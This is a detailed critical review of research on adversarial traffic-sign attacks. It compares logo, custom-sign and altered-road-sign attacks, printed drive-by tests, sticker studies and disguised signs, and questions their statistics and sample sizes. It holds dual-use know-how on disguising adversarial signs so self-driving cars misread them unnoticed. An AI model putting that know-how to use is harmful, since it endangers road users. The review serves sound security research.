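Road signs appear to be much better starting images than logos if these pictures are used as the in-distribution case, but worse if the auxiliary signs are used. Changing from small pictures to large ones lowers the in-distribution attack's VAS by 45 percentage points, more than the 31-point gap between the auxiliary signs and the logos. Image preparation therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the image shows a road sign.

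In the extended abstract *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin and colleagues report a digital success rate of 99.07%, which their evaluation later in the abstract shows was measured on 1,000 GTSRB traffic signs. The corresponding figure for logos is the 85.71% in the white-box table. The 99.07% could be misread as the rate for altered logos because the abstract's list of contributions names the Sign Embedding attack as the main one and attributes the rate to "our attack".

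Sitawarin and colleagues advise against comparing the GTSRB results with the others, because only the larger pictures need a mask and resizing. The mask leaves the program fewer pixels to change.

Re-sizing weakens the perturbation itself. Suppose a perturbation brightens and darkens alternate pixels along a row by the same amount. Enlarging it blends neighbouring pixels into a smooth wave. If the shrinking step then averages over the area of each original pixel, only half the change is left. In a checkerboard, which alternates in both directions, only a quarter is left. Broad patches of colour lose much less, but a search limited to them has fewer patterns to choose from. How much a real perturbation loses depends on its pattern and on the re-sizing method.

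The logos and the auxiliary signs both go through the mask and the re-sizing, so comparing those two is fair. Both steps make the attack harder, but anyone who wants to print the result needs them. For an attacker who can feed a digital file straight into the classifier, the GTSRB figures are more relevant, and a fair comparison for them would be a logo shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and attacked without a mask. If such logos also reached about 99%, the type of starting image would make little difference in purely digital attacks.

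### Comparing like with like

Sehwag and colleagues made a similar comparison with ordinary photographs. They attacked an animal and vehicle classifier with images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on, and from five other sources, including internet photographs, handwritten digits and random noise. Every attack had a randomly chosen target and no mask, and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the undefended network, the success rate rose rapidly to 100% for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

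When both attacks always succeed, the size of the change each one needs can still show which is easier. Sehwag and colleagues measured this in a related experiment, where the attacks also had to get past feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's output for a picture with its output for simplified copies. Measured by the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), in-distribution pictures needed an average change of 1.24, and pictures from the ImageNet photograph collection needed 1.00. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the averages were 5.67 for digits and 2.12 for CIFAR-10 pictures.

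So an out-of-distribution image may often be somewhat easier to turn into a chosen class than an in-distribution one, and high success rates for both can hide the difference. However, these experiments did not tilt the images or change the lighting, and the classes were not road signs. The results make the Logo attack's lead more believable but don't show how large it should be.

A fair test on road signs would have to hold several things constant, including resolution and mask size. Resolution is the easiest, since both kinds of picture can be resized the same way. Mask size depends on how much of the picture the sign fills. A round sign as wide as a square picture covers about 79% of it, but a sign half as wide covers only about 20%. If the logos filled more of their pictures than the auxiliary signs did, the program could change a larger share of each picture, and part of the Logo attack's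 lead may come from that extra area. Cropping every picture to the same margin would rule this out.

The size of the change is harder to equalise, because the sign attack penalises large perturbations but sets no fixed limit. Its search settings affect both the perturbation size and the success rate. Sitawarin and colleagues doubled the constant $K$ from 100 to 200, so that the attack optimises for a larger lead for the target class. On the auxiliary signs, this raised VAS from 54.34% to 59.69% and SPAS from 36.65% to 50.91%, while the average perturbation grew by about a third, from 37.71 to 50.53. This change closes half the gap in SPAS between the road signs and the logos, although the logos would presumably gain from it too.

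The attack on road signs succeeded much less often under other settings. With a penalty on the $L_2$ norm instead of the $L_1$ norm, VAS fell as low as 14.03%. A single success rate per attack is therefore of little use without the size of the change. A curve of success against size, like the one Sehwag and colleagues drew for their photographs, would allow a better comparison.

These trials give some support to the Logo attack's higher success rates. None of the 14 settings tried on the auxiliary signs came near its VAS of 85.71% or its SPAS of 65.07%. The attack settings were also chosen using results on the auxiliary signs, so any bias from that choice should favour the road signs.

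The choice of target classes could also distort the comparison. A speed limit of 30 is probably easier to turn into a speed limit of 80 than into a stop sign. On an adversarially trained network, Sehwag and colleagues found that in-distribution success fell from 22.9% with random targets to 5.1% when the target was the class the network considered least likely. Choosing targets at random helps to even this out. With 43 classes, 140 Logo attacks come to about three per class, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain a lead of 31 points. Using the same list of targets for every starting image would still be better, and it would take no extra work.

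### How much can seven logos show?

The 140 Logo attacks use only seven logos, with 20 attacks on each. Attacks on the same logo share its colours, outline and mask, so if one works, the others are probably more likely to work too. Twenty attacks on one logo therefore provide less information than attacks on 20 different logos would.

A VAS of 85.71% is 120 successes out of 140, or six sevenths. The attack could reach that rate by succeeding on about 17 of the 20 targets for every logo, or on all the targets for six logos and none for the seventh. In the first case, the attack would probably work with most logos. In the second, success would depend on the logo, and seven logos would be far too few to estimate how many are suitable.

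Statisticians allow for this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if attacks on the same logo are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With $n$ attacks in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent attacks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For the logos, $n$ is 140 and $m$ is 20. The table shows rough 95% margins of error for the white-box VAS, in percentage points, if $\rho$ is the same for logos and road signs. These margins are calculated from the published totals. Finding the true $\rho$ would require the success rates of the individual logos and signs.

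| $\rho$ | Effective number of Logo attacks | Margin, Logo | Margin, in-distribution | Margin, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | ±6 | ±5 | ±8 |
| 0.1 | 48 | ±10 | ±8 | ±13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | ±15 | ±12 | ±19 |
| 1 | 7 | ±26 | ±21 | ±33 |

The Logo attack's white-box lead of 31 points is larger than the margin of error in every row except the last, where each picture either always works or never does. The lead is therefore probably real for logos like these seven. Adding four logos that failed with every target would lower the rate to 120 out of 220, or 54.5%, about level with the road signs, but that many complete failures would be very unlikely. However, the logos tested were popular ones rather than a random sample of everything a car might pass, and a margin of error doesn't account for that choice.

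The evidence for the lead in transfer is much weaker. There were only 20 successful Logo attacks, all of which could have come from a single logo that transferred with all 20 targets. The difference from the road signs is about 7 percentage points. The margin of error is about 6 points if all attacks are independent but about 11 if $\rho$ is 0.1, so the data are compatible with no real difference.

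The Custom Sign attack uses only three blank discs, each combined with the same six shapes. Its low success rate could partly reflect the choice of shapes, so separate rates for the heart, the lettering and the other shapes would be more informative than the average.

The published in-distribution success rate of 54.34% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 440 attacks, since 239 would give 54.32% and 240 would give 54.55%. It does match 213 out of 392. The transfer result of 7.14% also fits this denominator (28 out of 392), as do 13 of the 14 VAS figures for different search settings. The remaining figure is off by only 0.01 points.

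The rates appear to leave out 48 of the 440 attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues report, though this is an inference from arithmetic. The first version counts only signs that the classifier reads correctly before the attack, but that rule can't explain the gap, because the classifier reads all 22 signs correctly. Including the 48 attacks wouldn't change the ranking. The in-distribution VAS would be 48.4% if they had all failed and 59.3% if they had all succeeded, and both figures lie between those for the Custom Sign attack and the Logo attack.

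A larger sample would take little work, because digital tests need no printing or driving. Sitawarin and colleagues report that each adversarial image took about 60 seconds to compute. At that speed, 20 targets for each of 100 logos would take about 33 hours, and comparing the results across logos would show how much success depends on the choice of logo.

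## Does the result hold when the signs are printed?

Printed signs from all three attacks made the system report the target class, sometimes from about 25 metres away. When only printable signs are compared, the Logo attack was the most successful on digital images but did worst on the road, while the Custom Sign attack rose from last place to first. Sitawarin and colleagues tested only two printed signs per attack, and they chose signs that had done well in simulation. The road test shows that such signs can work, but it is weak evidence about which attack works best.

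### The drive-by test

The researchers printed each sign as a poster 30 inches (76 cm) square and stuck it to a pole on the left side of the road. A camera behind the car's windshield filmed the approach at 30 frames per second. The car started about 25 metres from the sign and drove towards it at roughly 16 km/h. The recognition program used every fifth frame. Each white-box rate is an average of three runs.

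At that speed the approach takes between five and six seconds, which gives about 34 processed frames, about 74 centimetres apart. In a presentation of the results, Sitawarin and colleagues show sample frames from about 25, 15, 8 and 3 metres, and the classifier reported the target class with high confidence in all of them. A sign looks about eight times as wide at 3 metres as at 25, so the printed patterns worked across a large change in size. The samples don't show how often the patterns failed in the frames between them.

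For the transfer test, the researchers ran the videos from the earlier drives through the system again, with the Standard CNN in place of the Multi-scale CNN. The detector stayed the same, so both networks received the same crops.

The table sets drive-by success beside the simulated rates (SPAS) for all the digital signs.

| Attack | White-box, simulated | White-box, drive-by | Transfer, simulated | Transfer, drive-by |
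|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (auxiliary signs) | 36.65% | 92.82% | 6.08% | 96.68% |
| Logo | 65.07% | 52.50% | 12.57% | 32.73% |
| Custom Sign | 18.72% | 96.51% | 6.00% | 97.71% |

The average confidence differed little between the attacks, ranging from 0.94 to 0.97 in the white-box test and from 0.91 to 0.93 in transfer. The Logo attack did worse on the road because the classifier reported the target less often. When it did report the target, it was about as confident as with the other signs.

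Two out-of-distribution attacks, Logo and Custom Sign, were compared with altered road signs. In simulated white-box views, the Logo attack did better than the altered signs by 28 percentage points and the Custom Sign attack did worse by 18. This reversed when printed signs were tested on the road, where the Logo attack did worse by 40 points and the Custom Sign attack did better by 4.

*Rogue Signs*, by Sitawarin and colleagues, reports earlier figures from the same kind of drive, with two signs per attack. They are 95.74% for the road signs, 56.60% for the logos and 95.24% for the Custom Signs. The Logo attack is last in both sets of figures, but the top two are reversed. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of over 95% for the out-of-distribution attack as a whole, which is true of the Custom Signs but not the logos.

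The smallest frame counts that give these percentages are 45 out of 47, 30 out of 53 and 20 out of 21. If the last was 40 out of 42, the system failed to report the target in two frames each for the road signs and the Custom Signs, and which of those two attacks ranked first would depend on one or two frames.

### Why printed signs can do better than simulated ones

The Custom Sign attack succeeded in 18.72% of simulated views and 96.51% of detected frames on the road. The road rate is about five times as high because the two rates measure different things, not because printing and filming make a perturbation that much more effective. The biggest difference is in which signs each rate includes.

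The simulated rate is an average over all 180 Custom Signs, but most of those fail even as unaltered digital images, so nobody would print them. If the 53 digitally successful signs account for all the simulated successes, they work in about 64% of simulated views on average. The same calculation gives 67% for the road signs and 76% for the logos. The three attacks therefore have much closer success rates among signs worth printing, and choosing the best two signs from each probably narrows the gap further.

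The Logo attack's digital lead therefore mostly reflects how often its search finds a working sign, while drive-by success measures how well a few of the best signs survive printing and filming. An attack can easily do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. Which measure matters more depends on the attacker. As Sitawarin and colleagues point out, someone who needs only a few working signs can generate many and discard the failures, since each takes only about a minute of computing.

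The drive-by rate also leaves out every frame in which the detector misses the sign. The frame counts inferred from *Rogue Signs* allow a rough estimate of the effect. If each of the two signs per attack got one approach, the system processed about 68 frames per attack, and the detector would have found the road signs in 47 of them, the logos in 53 and the Custom Signs in 42. Success would then be about 66% of all processed frames for the road signs, 44% for the logos and 59% for the Custom Signs. These estimates are guesswork from rounded percentages, but they show that the success rate could be much lower if it included missed frames.

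The number of frames also makes the test look larger than it is. Three runs past two signs give about 200 processed frames, but these all show the same two objects from slightly different positions. If frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 frames provide about as much information as four independent ones, by the formula used earlier for the seven logos. With a correlation of 0.1, they would still be equivalent to only about 18 independent frames.

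A simpler calculation compares the six signs instead of the individual frames. If the published white-box rates are averages of two signs with equal weight, each altered road sign succeeded in at least 85% of detected frames and each Custom Sign in at least 93%. Both logos were below 60%. If the type of attack made no difference, the two logos would have the two lowest success rates one time in 15, and the two lowest rates would belong to the same attack, whichever it was, one time in five. The Logo attack's poor result on the road may well be real, but the evidence for it is modest.

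A better comparison would print perhaps ten signs per attack, chosen at random from those that work in digital tests. It should also include the unaltered logos and blank discs as controls. The classifier already labels some blank discs as road signs with high confidence, and driving past the controls would show how often this happens without an attack.

### The two logos

In the last version of *DARTS*, Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the low Logo rate to the choice of signs, because the logo had a harder target while the in-distribution test involved two similar speed limit signs. With so few signs, the targets could affect the order of the rates. The frames in *Rogue Signs* show an altered logo classified as "no passing" and a "Hello, World!" disc classified as "stop", so the two attacks had different targets in those frames.

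A hard target doesn't fully explain the result, though. It should also have lowered the logo's success in simulation, but the researchers printed only signs that did well there. The explanation works only if the target became harder mainly in print. This could happen if the target's score was far enough above the other classes' scores to withstand the simulated tilts and brightness changes, but not real light, ink and camera noise.

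The size of the change may also have contributed. Only the Custom Sign attack doesn't penalize larger changes, and strong colours in broad patches should survive printing and photographing better than faint ones. But the altered road signs had the same penalty as the logos and still reached 92.82%, so size can't be the whole explanation either.

The Logo figures in the table above, 52.50% in the white-box test and 32.73% in transfer, seem to belong to different signs. In the first version of *DARTS*, the logo that reached 52.50% in the white-box test transferred at 0.00%. A different logo reached 47.43% in the white-box test and 32.73% in transfer. The two logos' average in transfer would be about 16%, half the published figure.

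The last version describes the white-box rates as averages of two signs, which doesn't fit the first version, because 52.50% and 47.43% average to 49.97%. The discrepancy hardly matters for the white-box result, since both logos worked in about half the detected frames on either reading, but it matters a good deal for transfer, where one of the logos didn't work at all.

The other two attacks transferred surprisingly well on the road. In simulation, their success rate on the second network was about a sixth of the white-box rate for road signs and a third for Custom Signs. On the road, both did slightly better on the second network than on the one they were made for. Signs that work from many angles may also transfer more easily, so choosing the best signs may have raised the transfer rates too. With so few signs, it could also be luck. Either way, the result shows that a printed sign can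 fool a network its maker had no access to, though it gives little idea of how often a typical sign would.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

Researchers disagreed in 2017 about whether adversarial signs could work outside a computer. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes an attack on the camera lens instead of the sign, summarizes the dispute and says that attacks that work digitally often fail on physical objects.

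Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues report the best-known positive result in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it "speed limit 45". The classifier gave that label in 100% of images taken in a laboratory from various set distances and angles, and in 84.8% of video frames from a car driving towards the sign.

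A second network, trained on the German signs used in *DARTS*, was fooled in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. It was fooled less often than the first network in the stationary tests, but slightly more often in the video from the moving car. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that even stationary tests with real objects and a real camera may not predict which network will be fooled more often in a moving car.

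The search behind the stickers differs from the one in *DARTS* in two ways that matter for printing. First, it uses photographs of real signs as well as computer-generated changes, because Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation alone could miss physical effects. Second, it adds a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

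Here $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set of printable colours. For each colour in the perturbation, the formula multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours. A printable colour is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.

The search in *DARTS* uses neither real photographs nor printable colours, and its altered road signs still reached 92.82%. The networks, signs and targets were different, though, so the result doesn't show that those features are unnecessary. The stickers and the Custom Sign attack both confine the change to chosen shapes and make it plainly visible, and both did well in a moving car.

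All of these signs were in-distribution, because the starting image was a stop sign. The experiment therefore supports the claim that printed attacks can work, but it can't show whether a logo would have worked better or worse.

### The sceptical tests

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, published in July 2017, the month the sticker study first appeared. They photographed stop signs from a car, computed adversarial versions of the cropped signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances were equivalent to a few metres on the road.

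They attacked 100 signs using YOLO, a neural network that finds and names objects in a single step, and another 30 using a traffic sign classifier. They tested all the photographs with YOLO. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful attacks that stop working once the image is printed and photographed.

| Method | Computed on YOLO, 0.5 m | Computed on YOLO, 1.5 m | Computed on classifier, 0.5 m | Computed on classifier, 1.5 m |
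|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign (one large step) | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative (many small steps) | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS (search for a small change) | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would read most frames correctly, because an attack works only within a small range of distances. In five of the six pairs of results, the attack did worse at 1.5 metres, which is consistent with this conclusion. The exception is the fast sign attack computed on the classifier, which did much better from further away. The authors think its pattern was coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up from a distance.

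Some of these percentages come from very small samples. YOLO recognised only 28% to 30% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. Each of the twelve destruction rates matches a whole number of signs out of the unaltered prints that YOLO recognised, which would be 65 and 28 signs in the first two columns and 20 and 9 in the last two. If the rates were calculated this way, the 22% is two signs out of nine.

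Lu and colleagues also found that YOLO recognised 11% of the unaltered digital crops but 65% of the same crops when they were printed and photographed from half a metre. They suggest that the contrasting background helped. Printing can therefore change how well a system recognises a sign even without a perturbation. A comparison between digital and printed attacks will include this effect, which is why printed controls matter.

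The sceptical tests and the drive-by test conflict less than their conclusions suggest. None of the three methods that Lu and colleagues used averages over different views, and the attack in *DARTS* also lost much of its success in simulated views without averaging. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could make a sign that fools a network from most positions. The stickers and the drive-by test show that this is possible for classifiers.

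Detectors took longer to fool than classifiers. As *Adversarial camera stickers* recounts, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the sticker attack did not fool the then-leading detectors. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described an attack that fooled two of them, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their detector finds only circles, so the perturbation in the drive-by test had to leave the sign's outline visible but did not have to fool the detector.

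### Larger changes lose less

The benchmark of Hingun and colleagues, who drew stickers onto thousands of road signs in street photographs, provides the most extensive evidence on whether simulation predicts the real result. The earlier comparison with a simpler simulation used only their smallest sticker. The table below shows success rates for all three sizes, averaged over the three undefended detectors.

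| Sticker | Simple simulation | Signs in street photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 72.9% | 35.4% | 37.5 points |
| 10 × 20 inches | 84.0% | 49.1% | 34.9 points |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 98.7% | 83.9% | 14.8 points |

The gap is less than half as large for the biggest stickers. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since the simulated rate can't rise much above 98.7%, but the rate on real signs also more than doubles. Hingun and colleagues note that earlier experiments used stickers close to the biggest size, and they think this explains those experiments' high success rates.

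If the same holds for other kinds of sign, simulations will overstate the success of attacks that keep their changes small and be more accurate for attacks that don't. That would fit the fall in the Logo attack's success rate and the rise in the Custom Sign attack's, but not how well the altered road signs did.

Making the simulation more varied may not be enough to close the gap. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes or noise to the search for a sticker, the share of signs that the detectors missed or misread hardly changed. For one detector, it was 15.4% without these additions and 15.4% to 16.1% with them.

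The benchmark isn't a printed test either, and its digital stickers differ somewhat from printed ones. The researchers checked its realism against 44 pairs of photographs of 11 signs in four scenes, each pair showing a sign with and without a printed sticker. Their method of placing the sticker had an error about a third lower than simple shifting and scaling, but the colours were still off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

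Hingun and colleagues also criticize small printed tests, and they include *DARTS* among them, although Sitawarin led that study and shares first authorship of the benchmark. They accept such tests as proof that an attack is possible, but consider the samples too small for statistical conclusions. They also argue that differences in printers, angles and lighting make it impossible to compare results across papers.

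Their method could allow a much larger comparison of logos with road signs. One version of the benchmark has 7,971 circular signs, and the program can draw any digital pattern onto a sign, matching its angle and estimating the lighting. Researchers could cover each circular sign completely with an altered logo, an altered road sign or a Custom Sign, and run the result through a recognition system. This would test every attack on the same streets and in the same light, with thousands of signs per attack instead of two. Researchers could then print a smaller, randomly chosen set of signs to check whether the attacks rank in the same order on the road.

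## Why might starting from something other than a sign help an attacker?

A logo might be easier than a road sign to alter so that the classifier assigns it to the target class, or the altered logo might be more useful on a street. These advantages are independent, so an attacker might still prefer a logo that needs more computing and a larger change if the result doesn't attract attention.

### The margin argument

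A logo may be easier than a real road sign to turn into an adversarial example. Training makes the classifier give a real sign's correct class the highest logit, usually by a wide margin. The classifier is not trained on logos, so a logo's top class should lead by less, and the perturbation should have a smaller gap to close.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a speed limit sign a logit of 18 for its own class and 3 for "stop", the attacker's target. It gives a logo 5 for "bicycles crossing", the logo's top class, and also 3 for "stop". The target trails by 15 on the road sign and by 2 on the logo. After softmax, the speed limit class is about 3.3 million times as probable as "stop" on the road sign, but "bicycles crossing" is only about 7 times as probable as "stop" on the logo. If each unit of perturbation narrows the gap by one, the attacker needs just over 15 units for the road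 sign and just over 2 for the logo.

That last assumption matters a good deal. Near the starting image, the size of the change needed is roughly

$$\text{size of change} \approx \frac{\phi_{\text{top}}(x)-\phi_T(x)}{s(x)}$$

where the top line is the margin and $s(x)$ is the most that one unit of perturbation can narrow it. Suppose $s$ is 5 for the road sign and 0.5 for the logo. The road sign then needs 3 units and the logo needs 4, despite its smaller margin. Training on road signs doesn't fix how steeply the logits change around a logo, so $s$ could be larger or smaller there.

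The advantage also shrinks if the attacker wants the target class to score well above the other classes. This table shows how much the perturbation has to change the gap in the invented example.

| Lead wanted for the target | Road sign | Logo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 115 | 102 | 1.1 |

In Sitawarin and colleagues' attack, the search gains nothing from raising the target's lead above a constant $K$, which they set to 100. Doubling $K$ changed their results markedly, so the target's lead had almost certainly already reached 100 on some copies. With leads that large, a head start of 13 has little effect on the size of the final perturbation. It could still matter for difficult pictures, where the search barely gets the target ahead.

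Low confidence is also weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. In the example from *Rogue Signs*, the classifier labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. The other 42 classes share the remaining 0.41, so the strongest of them has a confidence of at least 0.41/42. The top class's logit is therefore at most 4.1 higher than that class's. But it could exceed the logits of the other 41 classes by any amount, which matters because these experiments used random targets. High confidence is more informative, because if a real sign is classified with a confidence of 0.999, the top class's logit is at least 6.9 higher than every other class's.

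A printed sign also has to fool the classifier from many angles. If the attack starts from a road sign, the target class usually has to outscore the same class in every view. If it starts from a logo, the top class changes with the view, so the target may have to outscore several classes, each by a small margin. It isn't obvious which is easier.

### What the perturbation adds over 100 views

To test how stable the labels are, Sitawarin and colleagues made 100 randomly transformed copies of each picture and recorded the most frequent labels and the average confidence for each. Real road signs kept their correct label, while unaltered logos got varying labels with low average confidence. The classifier consistently gave the altered logos the target label with high confidence, even though its training data contained no logos.

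Getting the same label from frame to frame matters as much to the attacker as getting it with high confidence. Suppose a system accepts a sign only when five frames in a row give the same label, and that the frames are independent. An unaltered logo that gets its most common label in 40% of frames would pass with that label about 1% of the time. An altered logo that gets the target label in 95% of frames would pass about 77% of the time. Neighbouring frames on a real road resemble each other, so both figures would probably be higher.

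The altered logos in this check came from successful attacks, so they show how well an adversarial logo can work. Across all 140 Logo attacks, the target label appeared in about two thirds of simulated views. The check supports the premise of the margin argument, that the classifier has no settled label for a logo. It does not show whether logos are easier to turn into adversarial examples, because it does not measure how far the target label's score was below the top score before the attack or how much the logo had to change.

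### Discs, benchmark signs and noise

The Custom Sign attack, which starts from blank discs, had the lowest digital success rate. The margin argument could explain this, because the classifier gives blank discs high confidence, so their margins should be wider than those of logos. But the attack was also limited to a chosen shape, which may explain the low rate on its own.

The discs also show that a margin in logits is a poor measure of distance. At a confidence of 0.9, the top class's logit exceeds every other by at least 2.2, yet Sitawarin and colleagues report that a slight change in camera angle may produce a different label. The logits must therefore change steeply around these pictures, and a confident label can be close to flipping. This applies only to the classes the disc flips between, such as "speed limit 30" and "priority road", and a target like "stop" could still be far away.

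The results for the small GTSRB pictures are harder to reconcile with the argument. These are real road signs of the kind the classifier was trained on, so their margins should be among the widest, but the sign attack converted 99% of them. Even the usual Carlini-Wagner attack converted 96%, with changes less than a hundredth as large on average. A wide margin evidently gives little protection when the attacker can change every pixel. It might matter more for printable signs, because the mask and the re-sizing restrict the search. That would fit with the Logo attack succeeding more often than the auxiliary signs, though other explanations are possible.

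Sehwag and colleagues provide another test with their classifier of animals and vehicles. They gave it 1,000 images of random noise and averaged its confidence in each of the ten classes. One class averaged 0.97, so the other nine shared the remaining 0.03. For unaltered ImageNet photographs, the highest average for any class was 0.29. By the margin argument, noise should be much harder than the photographs to push into most of the other classes. After the attack, however, both the noise and the photographs reached every class with an average confidence of at least 0.99.

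Both attacks succeeded so completely that these averages can't show which one needed the larger change. In the feature-squeezing experiment, out-of-distribution pictures needed smaller changes, which is better evidence that they are easier to convert. But those pictures differ from the training images in many ways besides their margins, so the reason is uncertain.

Researchers could test this directly by measuring how far the target class's score is below the top score on each starting image, then finding the smallest change that makes the attack succeed. They would use the same mask and resolution for logos and road signs, and wouldn't need to print anything. If logos need smaller changes only because their target classes start closer to the top score, the difference should disappear among images with equal gaps. If it remains, the gap isn't the main reason.

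### Creating a sign and altering one

Logos also have practical advantages that don't depend on the margin argument. Sitawarin and colleagues call logos "omnipresent", so an attacker has many places to put an altered one. A Custom Sign can use a shape or text that suits its surroundings. The attacker doesn't have to touch a road sign, and a passer-by may see nothing wrong.

The two kinds of attack can also affect a car differently. Altering an existing sign replaces a true instruction with a false one. If a car reads a stop sign as a speed limit, it may drive straight into a junction. A logo beside the road leaves the stop sign readable, so it can't easily cause that error, but it can add an instruction where none belongs, such as when a car on a fast open road reads the logo as a stop sign.

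A false speed limit further along the road could have much the same effect as altering the original sign. A limit stays in force after the car has passed the sign, so the false limit could replace the true one in the car's memory.

But an attacker can also create a false sign with an in-distribution attack, by putting up an altered road sign where no sign belongs. In the drive-by test, the altered road signs were new posters on a pole, as were the logos and Custom Signs, so the test compared three ways of creating a false sign.

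An attack meant to trigger false alarms in a content filter has to start from harmless pictures, because flagging a truly explicit one would be correct. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial service that screens uploaded pictures for objectionable content. They started with 30 pictures that the service rated "safe", including handwritten digits and random noise, and altered them until the service put them in each of its four other categories: suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. This took about 3,000 queries on average, and the mean confidence in the false category was 0.7. Someone who uploaded such pictures in bulk could waste human reviewers' time. An attacker who wants a false stop sign could also start from another road sign.

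### Would anyone notice?

The attacker can't use an ordinary logo as it is, and has to print an altered copy and put it up. The copy must also get past the detector, which in this system accepts only circles. All seven logos in the experiments were round. A rectangular shop sign would not reach the classifier unless it contained a circle, so there are fewer suitable places than logos.

Sitawarin and colleagues write that the changes to the logos are generally not very visible and usually blend in with the design, but they didn't test whether people would notice them.

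The measured size of a change is a doubtful substitute for such a test. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change by the usual measures. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. A driver who glances at a logo for a second has little time or reason to search.

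It may not even matter whether people notice a change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish several rules an attacker might have to follow. Under the strictest, the attacker receives a picture and may make only changes that no person can detect. Under a looser one, which they call "non-suspicious input", the attacker may make anything that looks like an ordinary object to a person. The looser rule seems to describe a roadside attack better, because few passers-by have the original logo to compare with, and an odd-looking poster isn't necessarily suspicious.

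The Logo attack may limit the size of its changes more than it needs to. Sehwag and colleagues justify this limit as a way to preserve the content the attacker wants to keep, which here is a logo that people still recognise. But a logo could stay recognisable after quite large changes to its colour or texture, and the attacker could also invent a new logo. The Custom Sign attack already uses some of this freedom.

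### Why not put up a counterfeit sign?

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that an attacker would bother with adversarial road signs. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

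An attacker can use a counterfeit to make a car detect a sign that isn't there, which isn't possible by covering a sign with a bag or knocking down its post. The attacker could print an accurate picture of a stop sign and mount it on a pole. A classifier that recognizes real stop signs well should recognize this one equally well, and the attacker wouldn't need access to the network or any computing. A picture can cause the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive the car. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs, and found many sellers of speed limit shirts in a quick web search.

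The best reason to start from something else, such as a logo, is that an altered logo can deceive the car without alerting the driver. Everyone can see a counterfeit stop sign, and someone may soon call the police about one in an absurd place. An altered logo affects only the cars that misread it, so it might stay up longer, and its owner could more easily deny any bad intent. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can have these benefits, but they found no convincing example in which the attacker strictly needed a change that people couldn't detect.

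The driver's ignorance can also work against the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder at a checkpoint with both a face recognition system and a human guard would prefer a good mask, which fools both, to patterned glasses, which fool only the machine. By the same reasoning, a counterfeit stop sign may be better for the attacker than an altered logo if a person is supervising the car. The driver has no reason to object when the car brakes at a stop sign, but if there is only a logo, the driver may realise that something is wrong and take over.

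So the disguise should help most when nobody is supervising the car, when the car reacts too quickly for the driver to correct it, or when the attacker mainly wants to avoid getting caught.

An attacker could also use a disguise other than an adversarial perturbation. Sitawarin and colleagues tried lenticular printing, which places a ridged plastic lens over two interlaced pictures so that the visible picture changes with the viewing angle. The driver might see one sign while a camera mounted higher on the car films another. This attack needs no information about the classifier. The researchers made three such signs, each switching between two traffic signs, and photographed them indoors from 1.9 metres away. The classifier identified the sign visible from the camera's height. One of the two pictures could instead be a logo.

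The geometry is less favourable to an attacker on a road. Indoors, lowering the camera from 1.5 to 0.8 metres changed the viewing angle by roughly 20 degrees, which was enough to switch the picture. At 25 metres, the same drop changes the angle by only about 1.6 degrees, so a driver and a camera behind the windshield would probably see the same picture for most of the approach.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a simpler disguise, tested on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance device. The researchers chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers look much like speed limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, since the device recognises a limit of 30 km/h but not 35. The advertisement already contained a 50, which could serve as a second false limit. The researchers call the change unobservable to humans. People can read the 30, but someone who hasn't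 seen the original has no reason to find it odd. Because the context hides the change, the attacker doesn't have to calculate a perturbation.

Researchers would need to test people as well as classifiers to show that disguise gives altered logos an advantage. Viewers who don't know the purpose of the test could watch films of a drive past unaltered logos, altered logos, Custom Signs and counterfeit road signs, then describe anything unusual. Asking them to compare two logos side by side wouldn't measure whether they would notice an altered logo while driving past. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if none of 60 viewers noticed an altered logo, the true share who would notice could still be about 5%. On a road used by 1,000 drivers a day, that would be 50 people a day.

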